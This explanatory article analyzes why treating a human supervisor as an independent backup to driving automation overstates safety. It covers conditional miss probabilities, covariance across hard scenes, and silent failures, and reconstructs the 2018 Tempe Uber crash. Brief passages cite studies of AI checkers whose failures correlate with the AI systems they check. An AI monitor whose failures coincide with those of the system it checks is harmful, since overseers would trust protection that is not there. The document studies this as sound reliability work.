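# Modeling a human supervisor as a dependent channel in automated-vehicle reliability analysis

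## What does it mean to count a human supervisor as a backup channel?

In the reliability analysis of automated vehicles, a human supervisor is a person whose job is to catch the driving automation's mistakes before they cause a crash. The driving automation is the hardware and software that steers, brakes and accelerates over long stretches while responding to traffic. Occasionally it does something, or fails to do something, that will cause a crash unless the supervisor intervenes. This event is called an automation failure.

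Anyone estimating how often a supervised automated vehicle will crash has to estimate failure rates for both the supervisor and the automation. *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) treats the supervisor and the test vehicle as a single system. The system's failure rate includes the rate at which the automation fails multiplied by the rate at which the supervisor fails to rescue the situation. This calculation treats the supervisor as a backup, much as engineers treat a spare pump or a second engine. Whether a person can be modeled the same way depends on what the person does in the vehicle.

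### Safety drivers and monitoring users

A safety driver is a trained person employed by a developer to supervise a vehicle during testing or early service. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, says in *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection* (2019) that this person should anticipate failures and control the vehicle during them. It recommends at least three years' driving experience, a drug test, closed-course practice in evasive maneuvers, and classroom lessons on the weaknesses of the vehicle's sensors. It also says candidates should like new technology without being naively confident in it. During early testing, it recommends having a second person aboard so that the driver can concentrate on safety.

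Robotaxi companies treat the safety driver as a temporary step toward driverless operation. In November 2026, the self-driving company Nuro removed the safety driver from the Lucid vehicles it is testing with Uber in the San Francisco Bay Area (GeekRadar, *Uber's Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver's seat empty*, 2026). Some local politicians would rather keep a person in the car. *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a proposed Minneapolis ordinance that would place paid human "safety monitors" in Waymo's robotaxis.

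A monitoring user is an ordinary driver who must watch the road while the automation drives, often in their own car. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the automation steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, which means monitoring its performance, responding when it acts wrongly, and doing any driving it leaves undone. At Level 3, the user no longer has to watch but must take over on request. A finished Level 4 or 5 vehicle needs no supervisor, but the consortium's safety drivers supervise prototypes of those two levels.

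Nobody interviews the buyer of a Level 2 car, limits how long they drive at a stretch or puts a second person in the passenger seat. In September 2026 a Democratic member of the US House urged the federal auto safety agency to act on misuse of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving systems, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). Under SAE International's definitions, a person who neglects to watch the road is still the driver, because the levels describe what a design requires of people, not how well they do it. A level number therefore does not give a miss probability. Trained test drivers and ordinary drivers have different enough jobs that SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) covers test drivers in the vehicle but excludes ordinary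 drivers of Level 1 and 2 features. It also excludes remote operators, a third kind of supervisor.

At the moment of failure, though, the supervisor and the ordinary driver face the same task. Suppose the vehicle begins to drift toward a concrete barrier at 65 miles an hour, covering about 95 feet each second. The supervisor has to notice the drift, understand that the automation is not about to correct it, decide whether to steer or brake, and act. An ordinary driver goes through similar steps with any hazard. The second step is harder for a supervisor, who has to judge the automation as well as the road. A car slowing ahead is no reason to intervene if the automation is about to brake, but waiting to find out uses up time. *Unsafe At Any Level*, a 2020 critique of the levels of driving automation, argues that the Level 2 definition obscures how much driver and automation depend on each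 other, since it leaves the driver to determine when to disengage a system whose workings the driver mostly cannot see.

A miss is a failure at any of these steps, whether the supervisor reacts too late or reacts in time but does the wrong thing. The second happened in the 1989 British Midland plane crash near Kegworth, England, where one engine failed and the pilot shut down the other.

### Channels, redundancy and the invented vehicle

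Engineers call each way a system can carry out a given safety function a channel, and a system with more than one channel for a function has redundancy. Here the function is avoiding a crash, and the two channels are the automation and the supervisor. Downer (2009) explains in *When Failure is an Option* that some redundant parts share the work all the time, like the engines of an airliner, while others stand idle until the system calls on them, like a backup generator. The supervisor is closer to the second kind.

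A standby channel's failures are visible only when the channel is needed. Each such occasion is a demand, and the useful measure is the probability of failure on demand, which is the fraction of demands on which the channel does not do its job. A backup generator that fails to start in 1 out of 100 blackouts has a probability of failure on demand of 0.01, no matter how much time passes between blackouts. For a human supervisor, a demand is an automation failure.

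An invented vehicle makes the arithmetic concrete. Its automation fails dangerously once in 10,000 miles on average. Counting each mile as one trial, the probability of an automation failure, written p_A, is 0.0001 per mile. Its supervisor, tested separately, misses 1 failure in 10. This is the stand-alone miss probability, p_M = 0.1, and "stand-alone" means that the figure comes from somewhere other than real automation failures: from staged hazards on a closed course, say, or from an assumption. If the two channels fail independently, the probability that both fail on a given mile is

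p_A × p_M = 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or one unprotected failure in 100,000 miles. Over a million miles the automation would fail about 100 times, and the supervisor would catch about 90 of those failures and miss about 10. The figure 0.00001 is the independence product. At an average of 25 miles an hour, 10,000 miles is 400 hours, so a safety driver working forty hours a week would wait about ten weeks between one demand and the next.

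This kind of multiplication is appealing because it yields a large gain in reliability for little testing. Downer describes two parts that each have a 0.0001 probability of failing over some period. If they are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.00000001, a ten-thousandfold improvement that nobody had to establish in a laboratory. The invented vehicle gains only a factor of ten, because people are much less reliable than aircraft parts. Even so, its developer can state a figure of one failure per 100,000 miles after observing that the automation fails once every 10,000 miles and running a fairly cheap test on the supervisor.

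*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) applies the same arithmetic outside driving, pairing a laboratory researcher who spots 80 percent of hazards with an AI assistant that spots 70 percent. Multiplying their miss rates, 0.2 and 0.3, gives a joint miss rate of 6 percent, which holds only if their errors are independent. Radpour warns that the most dangerous situation is when errors become correlated, for instance when people defer to a wrong AI output.

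### Independence, and two ways of losing it

Two channels are independent if the failure of one leaves the other's chance of failing unchanged, and dependent if it changes that chance. For the invented vehicle, independence means that the supervisor still misses exactly 1 time in 10 on the 1 in 10,000 miles on which the automation fails. Dependence can work in the supervisor's favor, since a failure that begins with a violent lurch may be easier to catch than the average staged hazard. The worry is that the supervisor is more likely to miss on those miles. Under an older definition from the international standard on the functional safety of road vehicles, reproduced in Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*, failures are dependent if their joint probability "cannot be expressed as the simple product of the unconditional probabilities."

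The current vocabulary of that standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), divides dependent failures into two kinds. In a common-cause failure, a single event or root cause directly causes two or more elements to fail. In a cascading failure, the failure of one element causes another to fail.

Two aircraft accidents that Downer recounts show the difference between a common cause and a cascade. In 1982 a British Airways 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean, and all four engines stopped within minutes. The ash was a common cause because it clogged all the engines, and no engine damaged another. In 1989 a failure cascaded through a United Airlines DC-10 when its tail engine exploded and the shrapnel cut all three hydraulic systems. The designers had made these systems redundant so that no single failure could disable the controls.

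Low sun can wash out a camera image and dazzle the supervisor at the same moment, which is a common cause. In a cascade, the vehicle's failure can disable the supervisor, as when an abrupt wrong maneuver throws the person who should be correcting it. Richman (2026) reported in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* that sudden braking and unpredictable maneuvers in Waymo and Zoox robotaxis had injured test drivers, some of whom needed months away from work. The two kinds of failure need different remedies. Engineers try to protect against a common cause by exposing the channels to different conditions, and against a cascade by containing the first failure, as the casing around a jet engine contains a broken blade.

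ISO wrote its definitions for safety-related systems built around electrical and electronic parts, so they apply only loosely to a driver. Neither definition fits one important effect well. A supervisor who has watched the automation drive correctly for ten weeks may have stopped watching closely because of that success, even though nothing has failed. The stand-alone figure of 1 in 10 may then describe a more alert supervisor than the one in the seat.

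### A channel that watches the other channel

A human supervisor has a large advantage over a duplicate computer because a person does not run the automation's code and so does not share its bugs. In 1996, the guidance computer of the European rocket Ariane 5 and its identical backup shut down within milliseconds of each other because both produced a number too big for their software to handle, and the rocket broke up. People can also sometimes improvise a response to a fault that no designer foresaw. Engineers call such differences between channels diversity, and they are the best reason to think that a supervisor's failures might occur on different miles from the automation's.

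A human supervisor observes the automated driving system throughout the trip, whereas the backup computer in a redundant pair usually works from the same inputs as its twin without assessing it. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, faced this difficulty when they modelled breast-cancer screening, where software marks suspicious features on X-ray films and a specialist decides whether to recall the patient. In their parallel model, the specialist examines the films alone before consulting the software's marks, so a cancer must escape detection twice to be missed. In their sequential model, the specialist sees the films and marks together, and the software may influence any part of the specialist's work. Without evidence that specialists keep to the parallel procedure, they thought the sequential model was safer to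 use, because people can slip into the sequential procedure without noticing. They also doubted that error rates for specialists working alone would apply to specialists using the software.

A supervisor in a moving car has no parallel procedure to follow, and sees the road and the automation's handling of it together from the first mile. Supervision is also harder to study in driving than in the clinic. A specialist has to give a verdict on every film, so a lapse can show up as a wrong answer, whereas a driving supervisor's inattention does no harm until the automation fails and leaves no trace in the crash record before then.

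The supervisor's behavior also changes with experience of the automation. In *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation*, Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues (2023) had seven people act as safety drivers over 25 laps of a route in Sydney, and compared each person's head direction with the positions of nearby cars and pedestrians. Attention fell gradually as the participants grew used to the vehicle. The sample is very small, and head direction is only a proxy for readiness to intervene, but a duplicate computer would not change in this way at all. Lorenzo Strigini, the lead author of the screening study, later made the same point about cars in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, which describes drivers as the last line of defense in the early steps toward autonomy, harder to assess than inanimate systems and likely to become less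 effective over time.

Finally, the first channel often alerts the second. Many vehicles detect some of their own faults and sound a warning, which makes the supervisor's job much easier than finding the fault unaided. SAE International distinguishes being receptive to an alert from monitoring with the example of a ringing telephone, which a person can notice without having monitored it. A Level 3 user only has to be receptive in this sense, whereas a monitoring user must not wait for an alert. But the warning comes from the same automation that has failed. Software that does not detect a pedestrian will neither brake nor raise an alarm. An automation failure that produces no warning is called a silent failure, and the only protection against it is the supervisor's own monitoring.

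Strigini and colleagues observed that engineers had separate techniques for assessing human and computer reliability but did not adequately understand systems that contain both. Human reliability analysis, which developed largely through work on nuclear plants, estimates the probability of human error in a task and uses five dependence levels to raise the probability of a second error after a first. Engineers of redundant hardware instead use common-cause models. The simplest uses a beta factor, the fraction of a channel's failures attributable to causes that also make the other channels fail.

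## Why does multiplying two failure probabilities overstate the protection?

Multiplying two probabilities is a sound way to find the chance that both failures happen, as long as the second number is the right one. Write A for an automation failure on a given mile and M for a miss by the supervisor. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(A and M) = p_A × c

Here c is the conditional miss probability, P(M|A), the chance that the supervisor misses given that the automation has failed. The identity holds whether or not the two channels are independent. The independence product replaces c with p_M, which is correct only if the two are equal.

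Of the invented vehicle's 100 automation failures in a million miles, the supervisor misses 10 if c is 0.1, 40 if c is 0.4, and all 100 if c is 1. Multiplying p_A by p_M therefore understates the joint failure probability by a factor of c/p_M. Since p_A does not enter that ratio, measuring the automation's failure rate more precisely does not reduce the error. Because c cannot exceed 1, the largest possible factor is 1/p_M, which increases as the supervisor's stand-alone score improves, from 10 for this supervisor to 100 for one who missed only 1 staged failure in 100.

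*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes measuring the same ratio for AI models that write software and AI models that check it. The checker's miss rate on flaws from other sources corresponds to p_M, and its miss rate on the builder's own flaws corresponds to c. A ratio above 1 means the builder and checker tend to fail together. For a vehicle, the comparison would be between the supervisor's miss rates on staged failures and on failures the automation itself produced.

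### Crashes that the supervisor causes

The identity covers only crashes that begin with the automation. A supervisor can also take the controls while the automation is driving correctly and cause a crash that would not otherwise have happened. If w is the probability per mile of such a crash, given that the automation has not failed, then

P(crash) = p_A × c + (1 − p_A) × w

A Waymo test driver had a crash of this kind in Mountain View, California, in October 2018. According to Waymo's collision report (2018), the vehicle was driving itself at about 21 miles an hour when a car on its left began to change lanes to avoid a box truck. The test driver took over and moved right, just as a motorcycle traveling at about 28 miles an hour entered that lane to overtake. The two collided, and the motorcyclist reported injuries. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) describes a simulation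 in which the automation slows, shifts slightly within its own lane and avoids the collision. Waymo ran the simulation itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but the maneuver is ordinary.

Remote operators have caused crashes too. In July 2025 a Tesla robotaxi would not move forward, and the safety monitor asked for support. A remote operator took over, accelerated, turned left and drove up a curb into a metal fence at 8 miles an hour. In January 2026 another remote operator, called in to help with navigation, drove into a construction barricade at 9 miles an hour. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that both crashes happened in Austin, with a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers aboard. Electrek (2026) counts a later crash in Houston as the third with a remote operator driving. The two Austin cases fit w imperfectly,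 because the automation needed help. But a vehicle that will not move is not about to hit a fence, so the operator introduced the danger by driving it.

The probability w that the supervisor causes a crash while the automation is working applies to nearly every mile, because 1 − p_A is almost 1. Suppose the hypothetical vehicle's supervisor causes one such crash per million miles. That adds a tolerable 1 crash to the 10 that the independence product predicts. But if the automation improved until it failed only once per million miles, the same supervisor would cause about as many crashes as they could prevent, even by catching every failure. Tests that only stage failures can't estimate w, because every trial calls for an intervention.

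### Miles that are hard for both

A supervisor's c can be well above p_M simply because some miles are harder than others for both the person and the machine. This can happen even if the supervisor doesn't grow bored, trust the automation too much or react to it in any other way.

To see this, sort the miles into scene types. Let q(s) be the fraction of miles in scene type s, a(s) the probability that the automation fails on such a mile, and m(s) the probability that the supervisor would miss a failure there. Summing over scene types gives the two familiar averages:

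p_A = Σ q(s) a(s)

p_M = Σ q(s) m(s)

Now assume that within any one scene type the two channels fail independently, which is generous to the developer. The probability that both fail on a mile of type s is then a(s) × m(s), and over all miles

P(A and M) = Σ q(s) a(s) m(s)

The right-hand side is the average of a product. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so

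P(A and M) = p_A × p_M + Cov(a, m)

The covariance is positive if scenes that are worse than average for the automation tend to be worse than average for the supervisor. It is zero if either channel is equally likely to fail in every scene. Multiplying the two failure probabilities is therefore correct for random computer faults that are as likely on a clear road as in fog.

Suppose 99 percent of the hypothetical vehicle's miles are ordinary and 1 percent are hard, with the values in the table below. The last two columns count events in a million miles of mixed driving.

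| Scene type | Share of miles | Automation failure per mile | Miss probability | Automation failures | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 0.00005 | 0.095 | 49.5 | 4.7 |
| Hard | 1% | 0.00505 | 0.6 | 50.5 | 30.3 |
| All | 100% | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 100 | 35 |

The automation still fails once in 10,000 miles on average, and the supervisor would still miss 1 failure in 10 on a mile picked at random. But the probability that both fail on the same mile is about 0.000035, which is 3.5 times the product of the two averages. The difference, 0.000025, is the covariance between the two failures. A developer who multiplied the averages would expect one unprotected failure in 100,000 miles, when the actual rate is about one in 29,000.

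The stand-alone figure understates c because it weights scenes by miles, and failures are not spread evenly over miles. About half of them occur on the 1 percent of miles where the supervisor misses 6 in 10. Weighting the two miss probabilities by their share of failures gives c = 0.495 × 0.095 + 0.505 × 0.6 = 0.35. A closed-course test could estimate c only if its staged hazards matched the real failures in kind and proportion.

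The same weighting can make training look better or worse than it is. A course that made the supervisor perfect on ordinary miles would cut p_M from 0.1 to 0.006 but reduce missed failures only from 35 to about 30. Halving the miss probability on hard miles would reduce missed failures to about 20, but p_M would fall only from 0.100 to 0.097, a change too small to detect with a few hundred staged hazards.

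Software engineers met this problem in the 1980s, when they tried to make systems very reliable by having separate teams write the same program and running the versions side by side. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 model, in which some inputs are more likely than others to make a randomly chosen version fail. In the paper's example, a program faces five possible inputs, one of which makes up 99 percent of use and causes no failures. A randomly chosen version fails with probability 0.0058. Squaring this gives 0.0000336 for a pair of versions, but the pair actually fails together with probability 0.0037, about 110 times as often, because almost all the failures occur on two difficult inputs. The teams in this model never communicate, so the dependence comes entirely from the inputs.

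The real programs behaved much the same way. In 1986 Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions on a million test cases, and the results overwhelmingly contradicted the assumption that the versions fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the experiment with 48 versions from AI coding agents, and Ghanem reports that replications of this kind in 2026 found substantial common-mode failure, in which versions fail together. Redundancy still helped in the 1986 data, where groups of three versions that decided by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. The invented supervisor also helps, catching 65 of every 100 failures on the mixed miles.

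In the Eckhardt and Lee model, two software teams working in the same way share one scale of difficulty, so the extra term added to the product of their failure probabilities is a variance, which cannot be negative. For a person and an automated vehicle, the term is a covariance because they do not share one scale. For example, a plastic bag blowing across the road may confuse the software but not the driver. The sign of the covariance depends on the scenes. According to Ghanem, it cannot be negative if a single underlying difficulty makes both channels more likely to fail as it rises. Fog comes close to meeting that condition for a camera and a pair of eyes.

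The assumption of independence within each scene type is doubtful. If it fails, the formula gains a third term, the average covariance within scene types, which may not be small. Any practical list of scene types is coarse. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) sorts driving into eight states, according to whether the vehicle is at an intersection, whether it is moving faster than 15 meters a second and whether it is braking for a hazard. These states suit the paper's purpose of predicting accidents from failures of perception and driving policy, but they would not separate glare from shade, or the first hour of a supervisor's shift from the sixth. Finer sorting would move more of the dependence into the covariance between scene types, where an analyst can see it, but would leave too few failures in each type to estimate a(s).

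### Why a correlation of 0.01 is not small

Engineers often describe dependence with a correlation coefficient, which is zero for independent failures and in general runs from −1 to 1. For two yes-or-no events it is the covariance of the events divided by both standard deviations:

r = (P(A and M) − p_A p_M) / √[p_A(1 − p_A) × p_M(1 − p_M)]

For the invented vehicle, the denominator is about 0.003. In the two-scene example, the numerator is 0.000025, so r is about 0.008. This correlation corresponds to 3.5 times as many unprotected failures as multiplying the two probabilities predicts, although most people would consider it negligible.

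The coefficient is small because these average failure probabilities limit it to at most 0.03. Two events cannot happen together more often than the rarer one happens, a limit that *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves for any number of components. The joint probability therefore cannot exceed p_A, or 0.0001, which gives a maximum correlation of (0.0001 − 0.00001) / 0.003 = 0.03. At that correlation, the supervisor misses every automation failure.

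Solving the formula for c gives a convenient rule for this vehicle:

c ≈ 0.1 + 30r

A correlation of 0.01 raises c to 0.4, so the supervisor misses four times as many failures as the product predicts. The multiplier of 30 applies only to this vehicle. If the automation failed one-tenth as often and p_M stayed the same, the multiplier would be about 95, and a correlation of 0.01 would be slightly above the mathematical maximum.

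Readers who know the literature on redundant perception systems are especially likely to mistake a correlation of 0.01 between a driver and a vehicle for independence, because the correlations in that literature are so much larger. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained pairs of neural networks to classify small images and measured correlations between their errors of 0.57 to 0.74, with the lower values when the two networks learned from separate data. Even within eight groups of images sorted by how uncertain the networks were, a rough stand-in for difficulty, the errors could not be treated as independent. Two networks with equal error rates can have any correlation up to 1, so 0.6 is still below the maximum.

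Even a small correlation between failures can make a joint failure much more likely. For two components that each fail with a small probability p, Gottschalk and colleagues show that the joint probability is roughly r × p + p², where r is the correlation between their failures. If each component fails with probability 0.0001, the probability that both fail is 0.00000001 when the failures are independent, but about 0.000001 when the correlation is 0.01, a hundredfold increase. They note that correlations as low as 0.01 are rare in nature, and they calculate that demonstrating a low enough correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, so testing each component separately saves nothing.

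For a supervised vehicle, it makes more sense to report c itself, which has an obvious meaning and always lies between 0 and 1. The data problem remains, since only the miles on which the automation fails provide information about c. The invented vehicle would take about 300,000 miles to produce 30 failures. The expected number of misses among them would be 3 if c were 0.1 and 10 or 11 if c were 0.35. That difference is large enough to tell the two values apart most of the time, but collecting the data would involve several crashes.

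### The same arithmetic for X-ray readers

In the sequential model of breast-cancer screening by Strigini and colleagues, the system misses a cancer exactly when the specialist does. They split that probability according to what the software did:

P(specialist fails) = P(software succeeds) × P(specialist fails | software succeeds) + P(software fails) × P(specialist fails | software fails)

This has the same form as the crash equation above. The specialist's failure rate after a software failure corresponds to c, and the rate after a software success corresponds to w. Both rates can take any value, so the model does not assume independence.

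They then let every quantity vary with the class of film, x, and defined an index:

t(x) = P(specialist fails | software fails, x) − P(specialist fails | software succeeds, x)

If t(x) is 1, the specialist is right exactly when the software is right. If t(x) is 0, the software's result has no effect on the specialist's. The numerical example uses invented values of realistic size for two classes of film that show cancer.

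| Class of film | Share in practice | Software fails | Specialist fails if software fails | Specialist fails if software succeeds | t(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Difficult | 10% | 0.41 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Together these give a system failure probability of 0.189. Making the software ten times better on the easy films, which are nine-tenths of the total, would lower this only to 0.187, because specialists do almost as well on those films without the software's help. The same tenfold gain on the difficult films would lower it to 0.171. Even perfect software would leave it at 0.166, since specialists also miss cancers that the software has correctly marked. Reducing it further would require changing how the specialists perform.

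Multiplying the software's average failure probability by the average of t(x), and adding the floor, gives about 0.175. This is 0.014 too low because it omits another covariance, between the software's failures and t(x). That covariance is positive because the software fails most often on the films where its failure does most harm. Strigini and colleagues also warn that a high t(x) doesn't prove that the software influences the specialist. It might mean that correct marks help the specialist, or only that the class mixes easier films, on which both succeed, with harder ones, on which both fail.

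The advice about where to improve the machine applies to driving almost unchanged. Crashes from wrong interventions are rare per mile, so t for a scene type nearly equals the conditional miss probability in those scenes. Making the invented vehicle's automation ten times better on either ordinary or hard miles removes about 45 of its 100 failures per million miles, so both upgrades lower p_A by about the same amount. But the upgrade on ordinary miles reduces missed failures from 35 to about 31, while the upgrade on hard miles reduces them to about 8.

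The warning about trials also applies to cars. In the screening example, 20 percent of the films in the trial were difficult, compared with 10 percent in the field, which raised the system's failure probability from 0.189 to 0.235. Someone with separate estimates for each class can correct for this by changing the weights, and a developer can do the same with closed-course results if the supervisor behaves the same way on the course and on the road. Strigini and colleagues had a similar concern about screening, where less than 1 percent of real cases are cancers. They worried that the much higher proportion in trials might change how specialists perform. The concern matters more in a car, because a closed course can stage ten failures in an afternoon, while the invented vehicle would take 100,000 miles to produce that many.

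Other parts of the model transfer poorly to driving. In screening, the software doesn't change the films, so an analyst can sort them before considering the software. But a car's automation helps create the scenes it encounters, for example by following too closely or stopping unexpectedly. Strigini made a related point about automatic safety monitors in vehicles, whose benefit depends on which hazardous states the main control system allows or generates. A software update can therefore change q(s) as well as a(s), and old weights may no longer fit. The model also assumes that the person's responses stay the same as the machine improves. According to the screening study, this is reasonable only for small changes, because people may be less attentive to a more dependable machine.

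### When the product is too pessimistic

The extra term in the covariance formula does not have to be positive. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, showed that programs developed by different methods could in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent. This requires that the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easier than average for the other.

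A supervised vehicle could have this property if its automation failed mainly in places that keep people alert. Suppose the difficult 1 percent of miles are in a crowded city center, where the supervisor misses 2 failures in 100, and the rest are on quiet roads, where the supervisor misses about 10 in 100. The automation fails as before. Both averages are unchanged, but the supervisor misses 6 failures in a million miles, so the independence product of 10 is pessimistic, and c is 0.06.

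A developer might also reduce the dependence deliberately, by warning the supervisor where the automation is likely to fail. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018) describes a model that learns to predict a driving model's failures two seconds ahead (about 190 feet at 65 miles an hour), so that the vehicle can hand the riskiest scenes to a human driver. But warnings help only with the failures they precede. Suppose a system flags 80 of every 100 failures, and the supervisor misses 5 percent of those and 35 percent of the 20 it doesn't flag. The supervisor then misses 4 + 7 = 11 failures, slightly more than the product of the two probabilities gives, so even this fairly good warning system does no more than cancel the positive dependence.

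Dependence can also add many more misses than it can remove. Multiplying the probabilities predicts that the supervisor will miss 10 of the invented vehicle's 100 failures in a million miles. Negative dependence can remove at most those 10, while positive dependence can add up to 90.

If a developer could show that the covariance was negative, multiplying would give a cautious estimate of the joint failure probability. Littlewood and colleagues thought nobody could justify assuming this in a real application at the time. The one negative correlation they cite comes from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which they call rather contrived, and establishing it took dozens of versions of the same program. A vehicle developer would need comparable evidence about people, with miss probabilities measured in the scenes where the automation fails.

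## What makes the supervisor more likely to fail when the automation fails?

In the two-scene example, the invented supervisor's c rose to 0.35 solely because some miles were harder than others for both channels. In practice, the automation and the company that runs the vehicle also affect the supervisor. Five links can raise c above p_M: a scene that neither channel can handle, a missing warning, too little time to respond once the failure becomes visible, reduced attention after a long run of good driving, and the loss of other protections because somebody trusted the supervisor or the automation to make up for them. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and investigators recorded enough detail to check for each link.

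### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV carrying Uber's experimental automation hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The main account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board, a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning fault. The SUV had been driving itself for 19 minutes on a route that Uber's test vehicles had already traveled about 50,000 times. The safety driver was alone in the vehicle, and her phone was streaming a television show. The vehicle's logs and the cabin video give this sequence:

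| Seconds before impact | Automation | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; software labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | New label: unknown object, not moving | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Label switches between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | New label: bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | New label: unknown object, partly in the SUV's lane; software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
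| 1.2 | New label: bicycle, in the SUV's path; software registers an emergency and suppresses braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | First alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | No further action | Starts to steer left |

The sensors detected Herzberg early, but the software could not correctly predict her path. Each time it changed an object's label, it discarded the object's earlier positions. Without them, it usually treated the object as stationary. When a label lasted a little longer, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along the adjacent lane. It never labeled her a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

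By the time the software determined that the pedestrian was in the SUV's path, avoiding her required harder braking than Uber let the automation use. Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers, so it had designed the system to suppress braking for one second in such an emergency. During that second, the software could check the hazard again or the safety driver could take over. After that, the system would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the SUV gradually. The SUV hit her at 39 miles an hour.

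### Scenes that defeat both channels

A scene that is hard for both channels, such as a road facing low sun, is a common cause because the glare would make it harder for the supervisor to see even if the automation were working. Such scenes raise c through the covariance described earlier.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) distinguishes shared faults from shared performance limits. Engineers can often prevent a hardware or software fault in one part from affecting another. When two parts perform poorly in the same conditions, engineers can reduce the overlap, for instance by using sensors that work on different principles, but cannot eliminate it. A person and a camera both depend on visible light, but radar does not, so a vehicle with radar encounters fewer scenes in which both it and its supervisor perform poorly.

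The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating a possible case of this kind. In March 2026 it opened an engineering analysis of how Tesla's Full Self-Driving system detects that poor visibility has degraded its performance, and how it warns the driver (NHTSA, 2026). The agency lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and says about 2.4 million vehicles have the system. The investigation concerns the cameras and the warnings, so any claim that glare or dust also blinded the drivers is an inference. The nine crashes can't be used to estimate c, because the list leaves out the occasions when a driver saw the problem and took over.

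Most of the evidence suggests that darkness was not a shared cause in Tempe, although the dashboard video shows Herzberg only about two seconds before impact. Radar detected her from about 350 feet. NTSB investigators who visited the road at the same hour found that the streetlights lit her path well enough, and that the video made the road look much darker than it was. In a police test, an officer driving the same SUV could see a colleague in similar dark clothes, holding a bicycle, from 637 feet before the impact site. The officer was driving at 5 miles an hour and knew what to look for, so the test overstates how far away an ordinary driver would have seen her, but 637 feet leaves a large margin.

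The scene was also difficult for the software in a way that it was not for a trained person. Uber's course for safety drivers included jaywalking pedestrians, and several of its drivers told investigators that they had encountered jaywalkers during testing. The only difficulty that the software and a driver plausibly shared was a curve, which the SUV was leaving when radar first detected Herzberg. Drivers on a curve seldom look beyond their own lane, so even an attentive driver might not have seen her until the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact.

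### Warnings that never come

In a silent failure, the supervisor has to find the automation's mistake unaided. This is a cascade because the automation's failure removes a cue the supervisor would otherwise have had.

When the automation fails, its supervisor may do worse than someone with no automation at all. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf's *Considering human/machine interactions* gives the example of a driver who misses an obstacle because the system gives no alert, but who would have seen it in an ordinary car. The driver has come to treat the lack of an alert as a sign that the road is clear. This effect is called automation bias. In a medical study that the paper cites, software induced errors even in people who stayed vigilant, followed the instructions and said that they did not trust it.

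Diversity between the channels can make a silent failure harder to recognize. *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) points out that a driver and the automation may perceive the same road very differently because they draw on different information. The more clearly a supervisor sees a pedestrian, the more natural it is to assume that the software has detected the pedestrian too and that the vehicle is about to slow down.

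Suppose the invented supervisor's stand-alone figure of 0.1 came from tests in which every staged failure came with a chime. If 60 of every 100 real failures are silent and the supervisor misses half of those, the supervisor will miss 30 silent failures and, at the tested rate, 4 of the other 40. That makes c 0.34, although 0.1 was accurate for failures with a chime.

The Tempe record leaves little doubt that a warning was missing. The automation reported no sensor or system failure at any point in the trip. For 4.4 seconds after the first detection, the software made no collision prediction that could have triggered an alert. For the next second, it had registered the emergency but, by design, gave no alert.

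About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the automation sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and the safety driver took control three seconds later. Her phone was streaming the same show as it was at the time of the crash, when she had no warning and did not respond in time. Two events cannot prove that the warning made the difference, and a disengagement is not an emergency. It is also uncertain whether any alert the software could have given would have saved Herzberg, since one given 1.2 seconds before impact would have been much too late for a three-second response.

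### Too little time

A supervisor can prevent a crash only between the moment when the automation's mistake becomes visible and the last moment at which braking or steering still works. Let B be the length of this window and R the time the supervisor needs to notice, decide and act. Leaving aside interventions that are quick but wrong,

c = P(R > B | A)

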